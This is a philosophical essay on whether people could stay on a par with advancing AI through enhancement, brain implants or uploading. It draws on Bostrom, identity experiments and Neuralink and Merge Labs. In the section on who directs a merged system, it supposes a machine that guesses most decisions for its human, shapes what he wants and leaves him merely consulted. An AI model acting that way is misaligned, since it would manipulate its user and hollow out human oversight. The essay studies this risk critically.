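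Even in Bostrom's story, some of the conditions are hard to meet. Early on, before your powers have left the normal human range, you stop spending weekends in the pub with your old friends and find new ones who discuss weightier things. By age 170 you speak a language that your unenhanced friends could not follow. You might keep up with people who had the same upgrades at the same time, so meeting the sixth condition depends on what other people decide. Your broad values last much better. You are still kind and still love music at the end, but that is because Bostrom wrote the story that way.

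Bostrom was asking whether a posthuman life could be good for someone, so he had no reason to consider how quickly she would have to change. But someone who wants to match AI systems that keep improving has to change at their pace. If a gradual and careful upgrade takes ten years and the AI systems double their abilities in one, she probably can't both meet the second condition and stay at parity.

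Bostrom also answers the philosopher Walter Glannon, who argued in 2002 that a life of 200 years or more would be undesirable because the memories and intentions that hold a person together could not extend over that much time. Bostrom replies that he can easily imagine projects that would take him hundreds of years, that old people often remember their early adulthood well, and that better memory would remove the problem of forgetting. But better memory would not by itself preserve a person's desires and character. Dave's enhanced memory could store every detail of how he felt about his daughter in 2030, and he might still look through the record with only mild curiosity, without feeling any of it again.

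*The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism* raises another problem for Bostrom's side. It argues that the usual reasons for wanting to become posthuman assume the intuitive view that one's own survival matters, while the usual reasons for thinking it possible assume the revisionary view that identity is only a matter of physical or psychological patterns. On the revisionary view, as Parfit argued, survival as such does not matter. The paper concludes that transhumanists, the people who favour such changes, cannot comfortably hold both views. A follower of Parfit can avoid the dilemma by wanting the pattern itself to continue. She can hope that her loves and projects carry on, and not mind whether their future owner is strictly her. But losing connectedness is then more serious for her than for anyone else, because the connections were all she hoped to keep.

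### Growing up

Bostrom's best-known argument compares becoming posthuman to growing up. An adult has vastly greater mental powers than he had as an infant, but he has lost some abilities, such as learning a language without an accent, and remembers nothing of his infancy. If a generous account of identity says that the infant survived these changes, it should also say that an adult could survive an equally large change into a posthuman. If a strict account says that the infant did not survive, then not surviving in that sense is no misfortune, since nobody thinks it bad for a child to grow up. Bostrom adds that if people usually matured into posthumans, they would pity anyone who failed to.

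This is a strong reply to Glannon, and to anyone else who says that losing touch with one's early self is always bad. Parents do not grieve because their daughter at thirty has forgotten her plans at three. The comparison is less helpful to someone deciding whether to go through centuries of upgrades, because billions of people have already reached adulthood and can describe it. Parents can guide a child towards it from experience, and the child absorbs values that the surrounding adults already hold and can recognise. Nobody has been through a hundred upgrades and can describe the result, and the upgrades may never lead to a settled state comparable to adulthood.

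A defender could say that the first people to try anything have no reports to go on, but later ones will have plenty. That is true, though the reports would need careful handling. An enhanced person who has lost interest in friendship may be delighted with the result, and an outsider would want her delight explained too. Adults' satisfaction with adulthood has the same weakness in principle. In practice, people tolerate this weakness because adults and children live side by side, and they can compare an adult who has become cruel or empty with many who have not.

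Infants also have less to lose. A two-year-old has attachments and a temperament, but no considered view of how to live and no promises to keep. Bostrom agrees that an adult's commitments might make becoming posthuman bad for him on balance. His example is Mr Bloggs, who is devoted to Mrs Bloggs, who very much does not want him to become posthuman. Bostrom treats this as a special case and says that people could keep most of their commitments, often more reliably, with posthuman powers. This is plausible for a promise to finish a book, but less so for a promise to go on loving someone, because greater powers might make that promise easier to keep or might make it seem old-fashioned.

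Childhood also gives a poor argument for the third test. Adults look after children's interests, and courts and parents make decisions for children, but they do so as guardians. Nobody thinks a man of forty can take a place reserved for children because he used to be one. Bostrom assumes that humans and posthumans would have the same moral status, so on his view the enhanced Dave's interests would count as much as anyone's. Whether Dave could still speak for people like his former self is a separate question, and the answer depends partly on which of his original links he has kept.

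### Which links matter most

The 98 per cent illustration treats every link as equal, so forgetting a telephone number counts as much as ceasing to care about other people. Hardly anyone thinks about identity this way. *The Essential Moral Self* (Strohminger and Nichols, 2014) reports five experiments on which parts of the mind people consider essential to identity. In one, participants recruited online read about a man who had a brain transplant after an accident. Different groups read that he had lost different faculties, such as his moral conscience, his memories of his life or his ability to recognise objects. Other experiments involved a drug that altered particular traits, or a soul that moved to a new body.

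People judged moral traits the most essential to identity, the self and the soul. Memory mattered fairly strongly, especially for personal and emotional events. Basic thinking and perception mattered least, about as little as purely physical features. If these judgments are a guide, radically enhancing Dave's working memory or eyesight, which are among the things he would most need to upgrade to keep up with AI, would do very little to make people doubt that he was Dave.

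Such stories are far from anyone's experience, so the same researchers' *Neurodegeneration and Identity* (2015) studied real cases by surveying 248 family members of patients with one of three neurodegenerative diseases. Frontotemporal dementia often damages empathy and social conduct early on, Alzheimer's disease is best known for destroying memory, and amyotrophic lateral sclerosis mainly attacks movement. Relatives reported the patient's symptoms and how much the patient still seemed like the same person. They saw the greatest change of identity in frontotemporal dementia and the least in amyotrophic lateral sclerosis. In the statistical model, moral change had the largest effect, while memory loss had no measurable effect once the other symptoms were taken into account.

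These changes were deteriorations caused by disease, and a survey of relatives cannot separate the symptoms as cleanly as an invented story can. Still, memory counted for strikingly little, given how much Bostrom and Glannon both emphasize it. The researchers also found that a patient's perceived change of identity accounted for the damage to the relationship between patient and carer. When Heiphetz, Strohminger and Young (2017) asked people how much various changes would alter who someone was, changes to widely shared moral beliefs, such as those about murder, mattered more than changes to controversial ones, such as those about abortion. The difference seemed to depend on how far people expected their relationships to suffer. Bostrom's condition about keeping old friends may therefore matter more than its place near the bottom of his list suggests.

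Not all moral changes count equally in judging whether someone is still the same person. In 1848 an explosion drove an iron rod through the head of Phineas Gage, a railway foreman in Vermont. He survived and even stayed conscious, as Shoemaker and Tobia recount in *Personal Identity*, but friends later said that he was "no longer Gage". His story became a standard example of a change of character so great that the original person no longer exists. Tobia noticed that Gage had also changed for the worse, and tested whether this mattered in *Personal Identity and the Phineas Gage Effect* (2015).

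In *Personal Identity and Dual Character Concepts*, Knobe reports a study about a man named Phineas who changed after an accident. Some participants read that he had been extremely kind and enjoyed helping people, but became cruel. Others read that he had been cruel and became kind. Everyone was then told that Art thought Phineas was still the same person, changed in some respects, while Bart thought the man before the accident and the man after it were two different people. Participants rated their agreement on a scale from 1 (strongly agree with Art) to 7 (strongly agree with Bart). They leaned further towards Bart when Phineas had become cruel than when he had become kind, although the size of the change was the same.

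Tobia suspects that the same effect influences how readers respond to one of Parfit's examples. A young Russian nobleman with socialist ideals plans to give away the land he will inherit, and he makes his wife promise to hold him to it. In middle age he loses his ideals and asks her to release him. She may feel that agreeing would betray the young man she married. In LSE's *Gauging Personal Identity*, Tobia points out that readers may be responding partly to a decline in the nobleman's character, not only to how much it has changed.

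But improvement also affects identity. *Investigating the Moral Self* reports that a 2016 study by Jesse Prinz and Shaun Nichols found that moral change, for better or worse, disrupted identity more than memory loss did. A replication of earlier work on the "true self", discussed in *Reply to decision letter #372*, is consistent with this on one measure. About 800 participants rated how far a change expressed someone's surface self, as opposed to the true self underneath. Morally good changes averaged 47.4 and morally bad ones 47.6, while neutral changes averaged 54.3. People seem to regard moral changes of either kind as coming from deeper in the self than neutral ones.

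The effect of direction would complicate any dispute about an enhanced person, because the two sides would disagree about whether he had changed for the better. Suppose that a hundred upgrades leave Dave impartial, so that he weighs a stranger's welfare, or an AI's, exactly as he weighs his daughter's. He may well think this an improvement, and so find it easy to believe that he is still Dave, only wiser. His daughter may think that he has lost something essential. In a commentary mentioned in The Brains Blog's *Neuroethics Symposium on Tobia's "Personal Identity, Direction of Change, and Neuroethics"*, Jennifer Rowe asks whether people would more readily accept the new Gage as the old one if he knowingly embraced his changed character. If they would, an enhanced person's own enthusiasm could win him recognition whether or not he deserved it. *Investigating the Moral Self* also reports that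 people who score higher on a test for psychopathic traits give moral change less weight in judging identity, and sometimes no extra weight at all. A population whose upgrades had dulled its moral concern might therefore be the least likely to notice that its members were no longer the same people.

In *Nothing Personal* (2018), Christina Starmans and Paul Bloom object that this whole line of research measures similarity rather than identity. A wife who says that her husband is not the man she married means that he has changed, not that someone else has replaced him. On their view, participants who call a cruel Phineas "a different person" likewise mean that he is very unlike his old self. Parfit made the same objection to what Lewis says about Methuselah.

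Tobia had tried to guard against this by having Art spell out that one person can change in some respects and still be the same person, but that may not have been enough. *One—But Not the Same* reports two preregistered studies that tested both Tobia's comparison and the one between losing one's conscience and losing one's memories again. Instead of presenting a philosophical debate between two characters, the researchers looked at how people use names and pronouns for the person before and after the change. They found no evidence that either difference affected whether participants considered him the same individual.

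Knobe offers one explanation for why it can be hard to say whether someone is still the "same person." Some concepts have two sets of criteria. A woman who runs experiments all day but does not care about evidence is a scientist by one set but not by the other. "Same person" may work this way too, so that the cruel Phineas is plainly still Phineas in one sense, but not in another sense that matters to his friends.

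If so, the experiments are weak evidence about whether Dave survives his upgrades, which continuity may already guarantee. They are much better evidence about what other people would want him to keep before they treated him as the man they knew. Unmodified people who thought he had grown callous could agree that he was still Dave and let him keep his house, but refuse to have him speak for them.

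## Merging with AI through brain implants

Dave's upgrades altered his own mind, whereas several technologists propose attaching a person's mind to an AI so that the two can keep pace with other AI systems together. A brain–computer interface would connect them by reading signals from the brain and sending them to a computer, and it might one day send signals back. If this worked, a person might gain most of the AI's abilities while keeping the brain they were born with.

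### The case for merging

Elon Musk founded the implant company Neuralink to merge humans with AI. *Could You Merge With AI?* (Turner and Schneider, 2020) quotes his 2017 hope for "some sort of merger of biological intelligence and machine intelligence". *AI as IA* (Erler and Müller, 2025) summarises his reasoning as being that AI will keep improving and make people obsolete unless they merge with it, but adds that how this would happen is much less clear. Musk is more definite about the speed of the connection, predicting in Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant* that the company will beat the world record "by orders of magnitude".

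In *The Merge* (2017), Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, argued that two species will fight if both want to dominate the planet, and that everyone should want to be on one team whose members care about each other. He called merging with AI "probably our best-case scenario". Otherwise, he feared, humans would be a "biological bootloader" (a bootloader is a small program that starts a larger one) and then fade into a side branch of evolution.

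This argument is incomplete because merging some people with some AI systems would leave other systems separate, and those could still want the same things as the merged people. The merged people would have to be strong enough to compete with those systems, so Altman's argument depends on parity as much as Musk's does. Altman also used the word "merge" loosely, to include electrodes in the brain and perhaps everyone becoming close friends with a chatbot.

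Truthdig's *Sam Altman's Dangerous Singularity Delusions* makes the harsher charge that the outcome Altman considers good would itself mean humanity's disappearance. This goes further than Altman's essay, which contrasts a successful merge with humans fading away. But he also wrote that people would be the first species to design its own descendants, and a species can have descendants without surviving. His more recent language is gentler, with The Nation (2026) quoting him as wanting tools to "augment and elevate people" rather than entities to replace them.

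Altman has since co-founded a company, Merge Labs, to pursue the idea. It announced its launch in January 2026 with $252 million in funding, according to Observer's *Sam Altman’s Latest Startup Takes On Elon Musk’s Neuralink* (2026), and hopes to reach neurons with molecules and ultrasound instead of putting electrodes into brain tissue. Its founders are thinking "in decades rather than years". They want to raise the bandwidth of these interfaces "by several orders of magnitude", according to a company post quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Sam Altman raises $252 million for brain computer interface venture*. OpenAI explains in *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) that AI will help by interpreting people's intentions from "limited and noisy signals". As AI gets better at this, people will have to tell it less, so it will have to guess more of what they want.

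Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, made a more careful case in his essay *My techno-optimism* (2023). He expects someone to build a superintelligence eventually, unless a world government becomes powerful enough to stop every small group of programmers. He wants people and AI to work together much more closely because he thinks people using tools with their hands could not compete with a mind that thinks a thousand times faster. Brain–computer interfaces would come first, cutting the delay between person and machine from seconds to milliseconds, and uploading might follow. Buterin thinks this is the most natural way for people to keep real power over the world instead of becoming pets. He adds that it might make AI safer, because people who give feedback at every step have less reason to hand high-level planning to the machine, though this depends on how much feedback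 a person can give.

### What implants do so far

On 28 January 2024, a surgeon in Phoenix opened Noland Arbaugh's skull, and a Neuralink robot sewed fine threads of electrodes into his motor cortex, which controls movement. Arbaugh had lost the use of his body below the neck in a 2016 accident and had been operating a computer with a stick in his mouth. The implant reads neurons that would normally help to move his body, and software turns their activity into commands, so he can move a cursor by thinking about where it should go. *The Merge*, a magazine profile by Vance that shares its title with Altman's essay, overstates what the implant does by describing it as having AI fused into the brain.

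Neuralink had 21 participants by late January 2026, according to Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026), and more than 30 by late November. Engadget's *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients* (2026) reports that the US Food and Drug Administration had by then allowed the company to start a "pivotal" trial in people with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis. Silverman (2026) points out in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that the implant remains investigational, since permission to run a trial is not approval of the implant.

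Other implants restore speech. Constantin (2026), in *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy*, describes a man with ALS who used one every day for two years without researchers present. It produced his words with 99 per cent accuracy, and he works full time.

Researchers measure the speed of these devices in bits per second, where one bit is a choice between two equally likely options. In 2017, three people using an earlier interface at Stanford University reached 1.4, 2.2 and 3.7 bits per second. In October 2026, Neuralink claimed a record of 11.32 for controlling a cursor, up from its previous record of 10.39, and said that this beat most able-bodied people. Neuralink's figure for an able-bodied person using a mouse is 8 to 10, but nobody has independently checked the comparison, according to the Indian news outlet ETV Bharat (2026). Łysoń (2026), in *50 tysięcy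 godzin pracy ludzkiego mózgu nauczyło Neuralink nowej sztuczki*, warns that laboratories set different tasks, which makes their results hard to compare.

These implants restore lost abilities, but none has enhanced a healthy person. Erler and Müller would call moving a cursor by thought a "therapeutic enhancement", since it restores a normal ability by giving the patient an unusual one. The unusual ability does not improve memory or reasoning. Contrary Research reports that Neuralink plans to explore enhancement once its implant has proved consistently safe, and UNIAN's *Творець ChatGPT зайнявся розробкою технології об'єднання мозку людини з ШІ* gives 2030 as the company's target for implanting healthy people. UNIAN also reports that Altman has said he would not put an implant in his own head.

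### Ten bits a second

Neuralink's record is close to the 10 bits a second that Zheng and Meister estimate for human behaviour in general. For example, a fast typist produces 120 words a minute, or about 10 characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits a second. The senses take in about a billion bits a second.

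If the estimate is right, Neuralink's fastest users can already send nearly everything a person has to send, and the brain is the bottleneck. Paradromics, a rival, claims that its device can transfer more than 200 bits a second. The extra capacity would help with decoding speech, but it wouldn't let the user make twenty times as many decisions. Similarly, the millisecond delays Buterin describes would make help easier to get, but they wouldn't enable anyone to form a thousand judgments a second.

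An advocate of implants could object that the estimate covers only behaviour, and that thoughts may be richer than anything people say or do. A painter can picture a scene that would take her an hour to describe, and an interface that captured the picture would save her that hour. It is uncertain how much detail such pictures contain, but capturing them may bring some benefit.

A bolder advocate of merging could propose that the machine take part in a person's thinking, supplying memories and steps of reasoning as another brain region might. People would then no longer be limited by how fast they type or speak. But they would lose the main attraction of merging, which was keeping their own mind and adding a machine to it. If a machine does part of Dave's thinking, it changes how he thinks, and his connectedness to his earlier self fades as it did with centuries of upgrades.

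### Who directs the merged system

Suppose Dave's brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second and he joins it to a machine that performs 10¹⁸. His brain then supplies about 0.1 per cent of the total. The figure for the brain is a rough guess, and estimates differ by orders of magnitude. At 10¹³ its share would be 0.001 per cent, and at 10¹⁷ about 9 per cent. Whichever figure is right, the brain's share shrinks as the machine grows, because the brain can't grow with it. If engineers make the machine a thousand times more powerful, the original 0.1 per cent becomes 0.0001 per cent.

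A person can do a small share of the computation and still have a large share of the control. A thermostat does almost none of the work of heating a house, but its setting determines the temperature. Choosing between plans also takes little information. Twenty yes-or-no answers are enough to pick one plan out of about a million, and Dave could give them in two seconds at ten bits a second. If the machine described the plans honestly and carried out the one he picked, he would be directing a system that did a thousand times more computing than he did.

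But the machine performs 10¹⁷ operations for every bit that Dave sends, and it uses them to choose which million plans to consider and how to describe them. Suppose that the result depends on a million yes-or-no decisions a second. Dave can make at most ten of them, or one in 100,000, and the machine has to make the rest by estimating what he wants. He is still in charge if that estimate is good and he can discover mistakes and stop the machine, but he is only being consulted if the machine would do the same thing whatever he answered. Competition would make it harder to keep him in charge, because a machine that waits for its human is slower than one that doesn't.

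Neuralink has tried a small version of this division of labour. In October 2026, its engineers described spending 72 hours at the home of a man who had lost his speech, building several new functions for his implant. With one of them, he thinks "Hey Neuralink" and then a task, and an AI agent called Grok carries it out on his computer by itself, according to Tesla Mag's *Neuralink : privé de parole, il téléphone de nouveau à sa femme*. This gives more control to someone who can't type or speak. But he directs Grok much as anyone else instructs an AI, with the implant replacing his voice, and he is no better than other users at checking the agent's work.

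A merged machine could also influence what its human wants. As evidence that the merge had already started, Altman said that phones tell people what to do, feeds determine how they feel and search engines decide what they think. He admitted that he found the algorithms very hard to resist. In his description, machines mostly influence people rather than the reverse, and an implant that could stimulate the brain would give them another way to do so. Dave might approve everything his machine proposed only because it had changed what he wanted.

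Kitamura (2025), in *Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids*, argues that the brain limits what a merged person can authentically consent to. In Kitamura's model, Φ is the brain's processing capacity and *I* is the flow of information between brain and machine. *I* cannot exceed Φ because the brain has to process all of that information. The capacity for consent increases with both Φ and *I*, so it is greatest when *I* equals Φ, and a faster machine cannot raise that maximum or the limit on *I*.

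This result depends on Kitamura's assumption that the processing that makes consent valid must happen in the user's brain. In the model, the ceiling rises only when brain tissue grown from stem cells is added, and the risk to identity is assumed to increase with the amount of tissue. Under these assumptions, people can keep up with AI only by risking their identity, which is the original dilemma.

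### Whether the merger would end the person

Turner and Schneider imagine a clinic in 2045 that sells a bundle of enhancements called Merge. Over five years, Merge gradually augments all of a customer's mental functions and transfers them to the cloud. They worry that the customer might not survive. If a person has essential properties, without which they would not exist, then knowingly trading one away for superintelligence amounts to suicide.

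On a biological theory of identity, Merge kills its customers by replacing the brain. On a psychological theory, they may survive if the enhancements do not change their memories and personalities too radically. Some philosophers hold that there is no self, in which case there is no self to lose. Turner and Schneider do not think anyone is in a position to settle the question, and recommend "metaphysical humility". They want regulators to require sellers to tell customers about the dispute, much as clinics counsel patients before genetic tests. They also provisionally advise people to choose biological enhancements over ones that replace brain tissue.

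They treat consciousness as a separate matter, and Schneider thinks it is easier to test. In her "chip test", surgeons replace tissue in a part of the brain responsible for consciousness with a chip, and researchers look for signs that the patient has lost some experience. A reported loss would be good evidence against the chip, but the lack of one would prove less, for the reason Prinz gave about uploads.

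Many people who expect to survive a merger think of the mind as software, which can gain new lines of code or move to another computer. Schneider calls this view patternism, because it identifies a person with a pattern of information processing. Nautilus' *Would You Survive a Merger with AI?* (2019), an excerpt from her book *Artificial You*, sets out her objection using Robert Sawyer's novel *Mindscan*. Jake Sullivan, who has an inoperable brain tumour, pays a company to scan his brain and give his pattern to an android. He expects to wake up as the android. Instead he gets out of the scanner as ill as before, while the android believes it is Jake. Both have the same pattern, but they are two people, so having Jake's pattern cannot be enough to make someone Jake.

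A patternist could add that a person must also follow a continuous path through space and time, which the man who walks away from the scanner does and the android doesn't. But Schneider points out that uploading would then no longer be a way to survive.

She is right about the scanner, but the objection is much weaker against implants, because nobody has copied Arbaugh and he follows one continuous path. A patternist who accepts the extra condition can welcome an implant, and perhaps also the gradual replacement of neurons in place. Merge is harder to defend because its customers end up in the cloud.

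Turner and Schneider's other objection is that a program is an abstract thing, like an equation. It has no location and causes nothing, whereas minds exist in time and make people act. A patternist can answer that a person is a particular run of a program rather than the program itself. A run happens in one place, takes time and has effects. This is a good answer, but two computers running the same program are carrying out two runs, so a patternist who gives this answer should agree with Schneider that Jake was never going to wake up as the android.

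Arbaugh has little to fear under any of these theories, since Neuralink's threads leave his brain in place and take over none of his thinking. The risk grows as a machine takes over more functions. "After too many changes," Schneider writes, "the person who remains may not even be you." An AI that kept improving could bring someone to that point well before the centuries of surgery would.

### Whether the machine could be part of the person

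So far the machine has been outside Dave. Chalmers and his fellow philosopher Andy Clark questioned this kind of boundary in *The Extended Mind* (1998). They imagine a woman called Inga who wants to visit a museum, remembers its address and goes there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up the address in his notebook and goes there too. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does the same job for Otto as memory does for Inga, and is therefore part of his mind. Their argument relies partly on Otto always having the notebook with him, being able to consult it easily and automatically trusting what it contains.

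If they are right, a machine can be part of Dave's mind even though it is made of silicon and sits outside his skull. Kitamura's assumption then looks too strict, because a decision Dave reached partly in the machine could still be his own. The 0.1 per cent would also matter less, because the other 99.9 per cent would be him too.

Turner and Schneider accept that external aids could strengthen psychological continuity by bringing back memories that a person would otherwise lose. They also suggest that a patient whose device is part of her own mind is not depending on anything outside herself, and so may be more autonomous with it than without it. They are less confident that such aids would help under narrative theories, which require a person to make a story out of their own life. Some wearable cameras already record a person's days, and software arranges the pictures into a story, so the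 person may not have made the story themselves.

Otto's notebook is easy to count as part of his mind because it has no aims and Otto wrote everything in it. An AI that plans and acts is more like an adviser. Erler and Müller mention the common view that a calculator doesn't improve anyone's mathematical ability but relieves them of the need to use it. A powerful enough AI could relieve Dave of the need to use almost any of his abilities. Clark and Chalmers's emphasis on trust adds to the problem, because the more automatically Dave trusts the machine, the stronger the case that it is part of his mind, and the less likely he is to notice when it stops doing what he wants.

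If a notebook can be part of Otto because of the job it does for him, then by the same reasoning a brain that supplies a few preferences to an enormous AI might be part of the AI. A defender of merging will say that the combination is still Dave because his brain is the part that cares what happens, and everything else serves it. That is reasonable as long as the machine takes its goals from Dave and changes them when he changes his mind. If the machine has goals of its own and also counts as part of him, then he acquired goals he didn't choose when he connected it.

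Dave would have a human body and a brain that surgeons had barely touched, so his claim to be a human party would look strong from the outside even if the machine composed every word he sent. Anyone negotiating with him would want to know whether he could refuse what the machine proposed and enforce that refusal. If he couldn't, he might be better off with a separate AI as his representative, because he could at least dismiss it without surgery.

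## Uploaded minds that outsource their own faculties

Uploaded people could rent a faculty such as arithmetic from a company, connect it directly to their minds without an implant, and stop using their own. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) imagines uploads replacing more and more of their faculties this way, until perhaps nobody conscious is left. He also imagines a future in which uploads stay conscious but give up everything they enjoy.

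Bostrom says there is no strong reason to think that unguided evolution leads to either future, or that it doesn't. He wants to weaken confidence that evolution will keep improving things, as it seems to have done so far. Suppose life died out early on 99.9 per cent of the planets where it began. Anyone able to wonder about this would still live on one of the other planets and see a long history of progress. The history of life on Earth is therefore poor evidence that progress was likely, let alone that it will continue.

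### Hiring arithmetic, language and judgment

The first scenario, which Bostrom calls "The Mindless Outsourcers", has five steps, and each depends on an assumption.

1. Some people upload and make many copies of themselves. This assumes that uploading works and that nobody limits copying.
2. Engineers learn to separate a mind's faculties into modules and to connect modules from different minds. This assumes that a faculty can work outside the mind it came from, perhaps after some training.
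3. Modules come to follow common standards, because a module that can communicate with many others earns more. This assumes that interchangeable parts work about as well as parts made for each other.
4. Uploads hire arithmetic, then language, and finally "executive-modules" that read their goals and run their lives for them. This assumes that the hired version is better value every time, even for making decisions.
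5. Uploads who prefer to do their own thinking earn less and gradually lose out, like hobbyists who knit their own cardigans trying to compete with a factory. This assumes that earnings determine whose copies multiply and that nobody protects the less efficient.

The third assumption is the easiest to doubt. Bostrom notes that an arithmetic module might work well only with a language module that fits it, and both might need a matching executive module. The most efficient bundle could then be about the size of a human mind. Economists similarly explain that firms employ staff instead of contracting out every task because finding suppliers and checking their work costs money. But Bostrom sees no compelling reason to expect human-sized bundles to be the most efficient. The human mind may be a good design only for brains made of neurons, which cannot swap parts or send large amounts of data to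 one another.

If minds that bundle their faculties on a human scale are outcompeted, single modules or vast colonies of modules might replace them. Bostrom thinks such a society could be richer and more intricate than any today, yet contain nobody whose welfare matters. A group or a part of a mind may have no welfare of its own. People value companies and states for what they do for their members, and a surgeon who removes a diseased part of a brain to help the rest harms no one. Bostrom fears a world of machines that feel nothing, but he would not object to one of conscious machines.

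He doesn't show that the colonies would feel nothing. Chalmers's argument about replacing neurons can't settle this, because outsourcing changes how a mind is organised. A functionalist might expect some colonies to be conscious and others not, depending on how their parts interact. The scenario therefore needs a sixth assumption, that the most productive arrangement is an unconscious one.

Suppose Dave uploads and makes these purchases one at a time. Buying an arithmetic module would hardly worry his friends, since the people Strohminger and Nichols surveyed thought basic thinking mattered little to identity. The executive module is a bigger change. It might keep Dave's goals as a list and carry them out more faithfully than he ever did, sending his daughter a thoughtful birthday present every year for a thousand years, but there might be nobody left who loved her. The system passes the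 values test if having the same values only means pursuing the same goals, but fails if somebody has to hold those values. Its claim to be a human stakeholder would resemble an executor's claim to speak for a dead man, which is real but limited to what the man wrote down.

### Conscious minds with no time for play

In the second scenario, "All-Work-And-No-Fun", the uploads remain conscious. Bostrom lists things that people enjoy for their own sake, including humour, love, games, art, friendship and parenting. People enjoy these things because doing so helped their ancestors survive and reproduce, but he sees no reason to be confident that it will keep helping. The minds that multiply fastest might do nothing but dull work aimed at improving "the eighth decimal of some economic output measure".

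People in today's rich countries have plenty of leisure and small families, which seems to count against this, but Bostrom replies that these conditions may not last. A man who wanted as many offspring as possible would donate to sperm banks at every opportunity, but few men do, because human desires evolved in different circumstances. Bostrom expects that if technology and society stood still for long enough, people would come to want descendants more directly or to dislike contraception. The average woman among the Hutterites, a religious group opposed to birth control, had nine children, according to his source. Rapid population growth could come much sooner with uploads, because a copy takes moments to make and is an adult from the start, and their numbers could drive incomes down towards the bare cost of running a mind.

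Sotala, in *Technology will destroy human nature*, illustrates the danger with a laboratory experiment. In 1967 the biologist Sol Spiegelman put viral RNA in a dish with the materials it needed to copy itself, then repeatedly moved some of the copies to a fresh dish. The strands that copied themselves fastest took over. After 74 generations, a strand of 4,500 bases had shrunk to 220, having lost everything it did not need for copying, such as the instructions for a protein coat. Sotala expects technology to have a similar effect by removing the constraints that make human traits useful. But Spiegelman's RNA was given its materials, whereas uploads would have to earn a living from one another, which might take humour and trust. The experiment is good evidence that selection can strip out useless parts quickly, but the dispute is over whether friendship would be useless.

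Values could disappear in this way without anyone changing his mind. Imagine a thousand copies of Dave who all start work loving his daughter. Their experiences differ, and after a year some still take evenings off to see her while others no longer bother. If employers order new copies only of those who no longer bother, copies who care about her become rare, even though every Dave is continuous with the man who uploaded and the devoted ones may be as devoted as ever. Dave could protect himself against drifting over centuries by comparing each new version with the original, but that would not help here unless he also controlled which versions other people copied.

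### A loss that nobody chose

Most of the choices in these scenarios are sensible. Suppose, with invented figures, that an upload earns 100 a year if he does his own accounts and 110 if he outsources the faculty. He gains 10 by outsourcing it whatever the other uploads do, and his refusal would not change what they do. All of them might prefer a world in which everyone kept the faculty, but any one of them would still do better by outsourcing it while the others held back. Economists call this a collective action problem, in which the person who takes an action gets the gain while everyone shares the harm.

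Assadi (2023) argues in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* that something like this has already happened on a huge scale. Farming gets more food from a given area than hunting and gathering does, so farmers had larger populations and tended to win when the two groups fought over land. Hunter-gatherers had to move away, take up farming or die. Over thousands of years nearly everyone became a farmer, even though early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers. The writer Jared Diamond called farming the worst mistake in human history. Assadi replies that it wasn't really a mistake, because nobody had chosen it, since Stone Age people had no means of deciding together.

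No one from that period left an account of what they wanted, and Assadi calls this only a plausible interpretation of the evidence. Farming also eventually led to medicine and literacy, so a change no one chose may turn out well. Assadi defines an "evolutionary future" as one where competition takes the world "in a direction that almost no one would have chosen", whether or not that direction is good. When competition destroys much of what people care about, he calls it value erosion, a term he credits to the political scientist Allan Dafoe.

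Whether people say they would have chosen such a future can depend on when they are asked. In the Hear This Idea interview *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*, Assadi explains that he means what people who lived before the change would have chosen. Those who live after it will probably think things are reasonable as they are, because most arrangements work better when the people in them approve. An upload descended from generations of tireless workers might feel no more regret about music than a modern farmer does about hunting. An outsider should treat the upload's contentment as cautiously as the delight of an enhanced person who has lost interest in friendship.

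### Dying out and falling behind

Bostrom uses the term "eudaemonic agents" for minds that stay conscious and still do worthwhile things for their own sake. He describes two ways competitors could beat them. Competitors might gradually take the agents' resources until the agents died out, as usually happens when one species displaces another. Or the agents might survive indefinitely, perhaps without falling in number, while their share of the population and of the world's wealth kept shrinking.

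In a hypothetical case, eudaemonic agents start with 99 per cent of all wealth and increase what they own by 1 per cent a year, while outsourcers start with 1 per cent and increase theirs by 2 per cent a year. After about 466 years each group owns half. After about 933 years the eudaemonic agents own 1 per cent of the total, although nobody has stolen from them and they are more than ten thousand times as rich as they were at the start. Among uploads, who could multiply in days, the same reversal might take far less time.

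Bostrom doubts that the eudaemonic agents could keep their property for ever in such a world. Even if they could, he would call the outcome a disaster, because the outsourcers would use up space, sunlight and matter that could have supported worthwhile lives. That judgment depends on counting the good lives that never happen as a loss. Someone who cares only about the people who already exist could accept the outcome because of the ten-thousandfold gain, but those people would still have lost parity. Their bargaining power depends on their share relative to everyone else's, and a party that owns 1 per cent of the world has little to offer or withhold, however comfortable it is.

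### Why display, bans and property rights might fail

Perhaps play and art would survive as ways for uploads to advertise their qualities. A peacock's tail is a reliable signal of health because only a healthy bird can bear the burden, and human wit and music may have evolved partly for similar reasons. Bostrom is sceptical, because many such displays evolved to attract mates, and uploads that reproduce by copying don't need mates. Uploads could also prove their qualities more easily by letting an auditor inspect them. And a display that uses up a lot of resources need not be worth having. For example, rival Kwakiutl chiefs in the Pacific Northwest held ceremonies in which they destroyed great quantities of their own wealth.

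A society might instead try to stop the dangerous types from appearing. Checking each copy against the original before running it would eliminate random errors. But Bostrom points out that a mind can also change by growing up, adding a faculty or encountering a new idea, and modules from different minds might combine in ways nobody foresaw. Preventing all this could require a society that allowed no experiments or reform. It would also be too late, because some people alive today would happily copy themselves many times and give up their leisure to get ahead, and there is no decent way to remove them. He thinks narrower laws might still help, such as a ban on building powerful AI with goals hostile to human values.

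Property rights look more promising, since people who value a eudaemonic life could pay for one, but Bostrom gives three reasons this might not be enough. Powerful competitors could steal from the eudaemonic agents, either openly or by getting governments to pass unfair laws. Even perfect enforcement would not cover resources in space that nobody owns yet. The agents' own values might also drift, although he suggests that pacts allowing trusted agents to reverse a change could reduce this risk.

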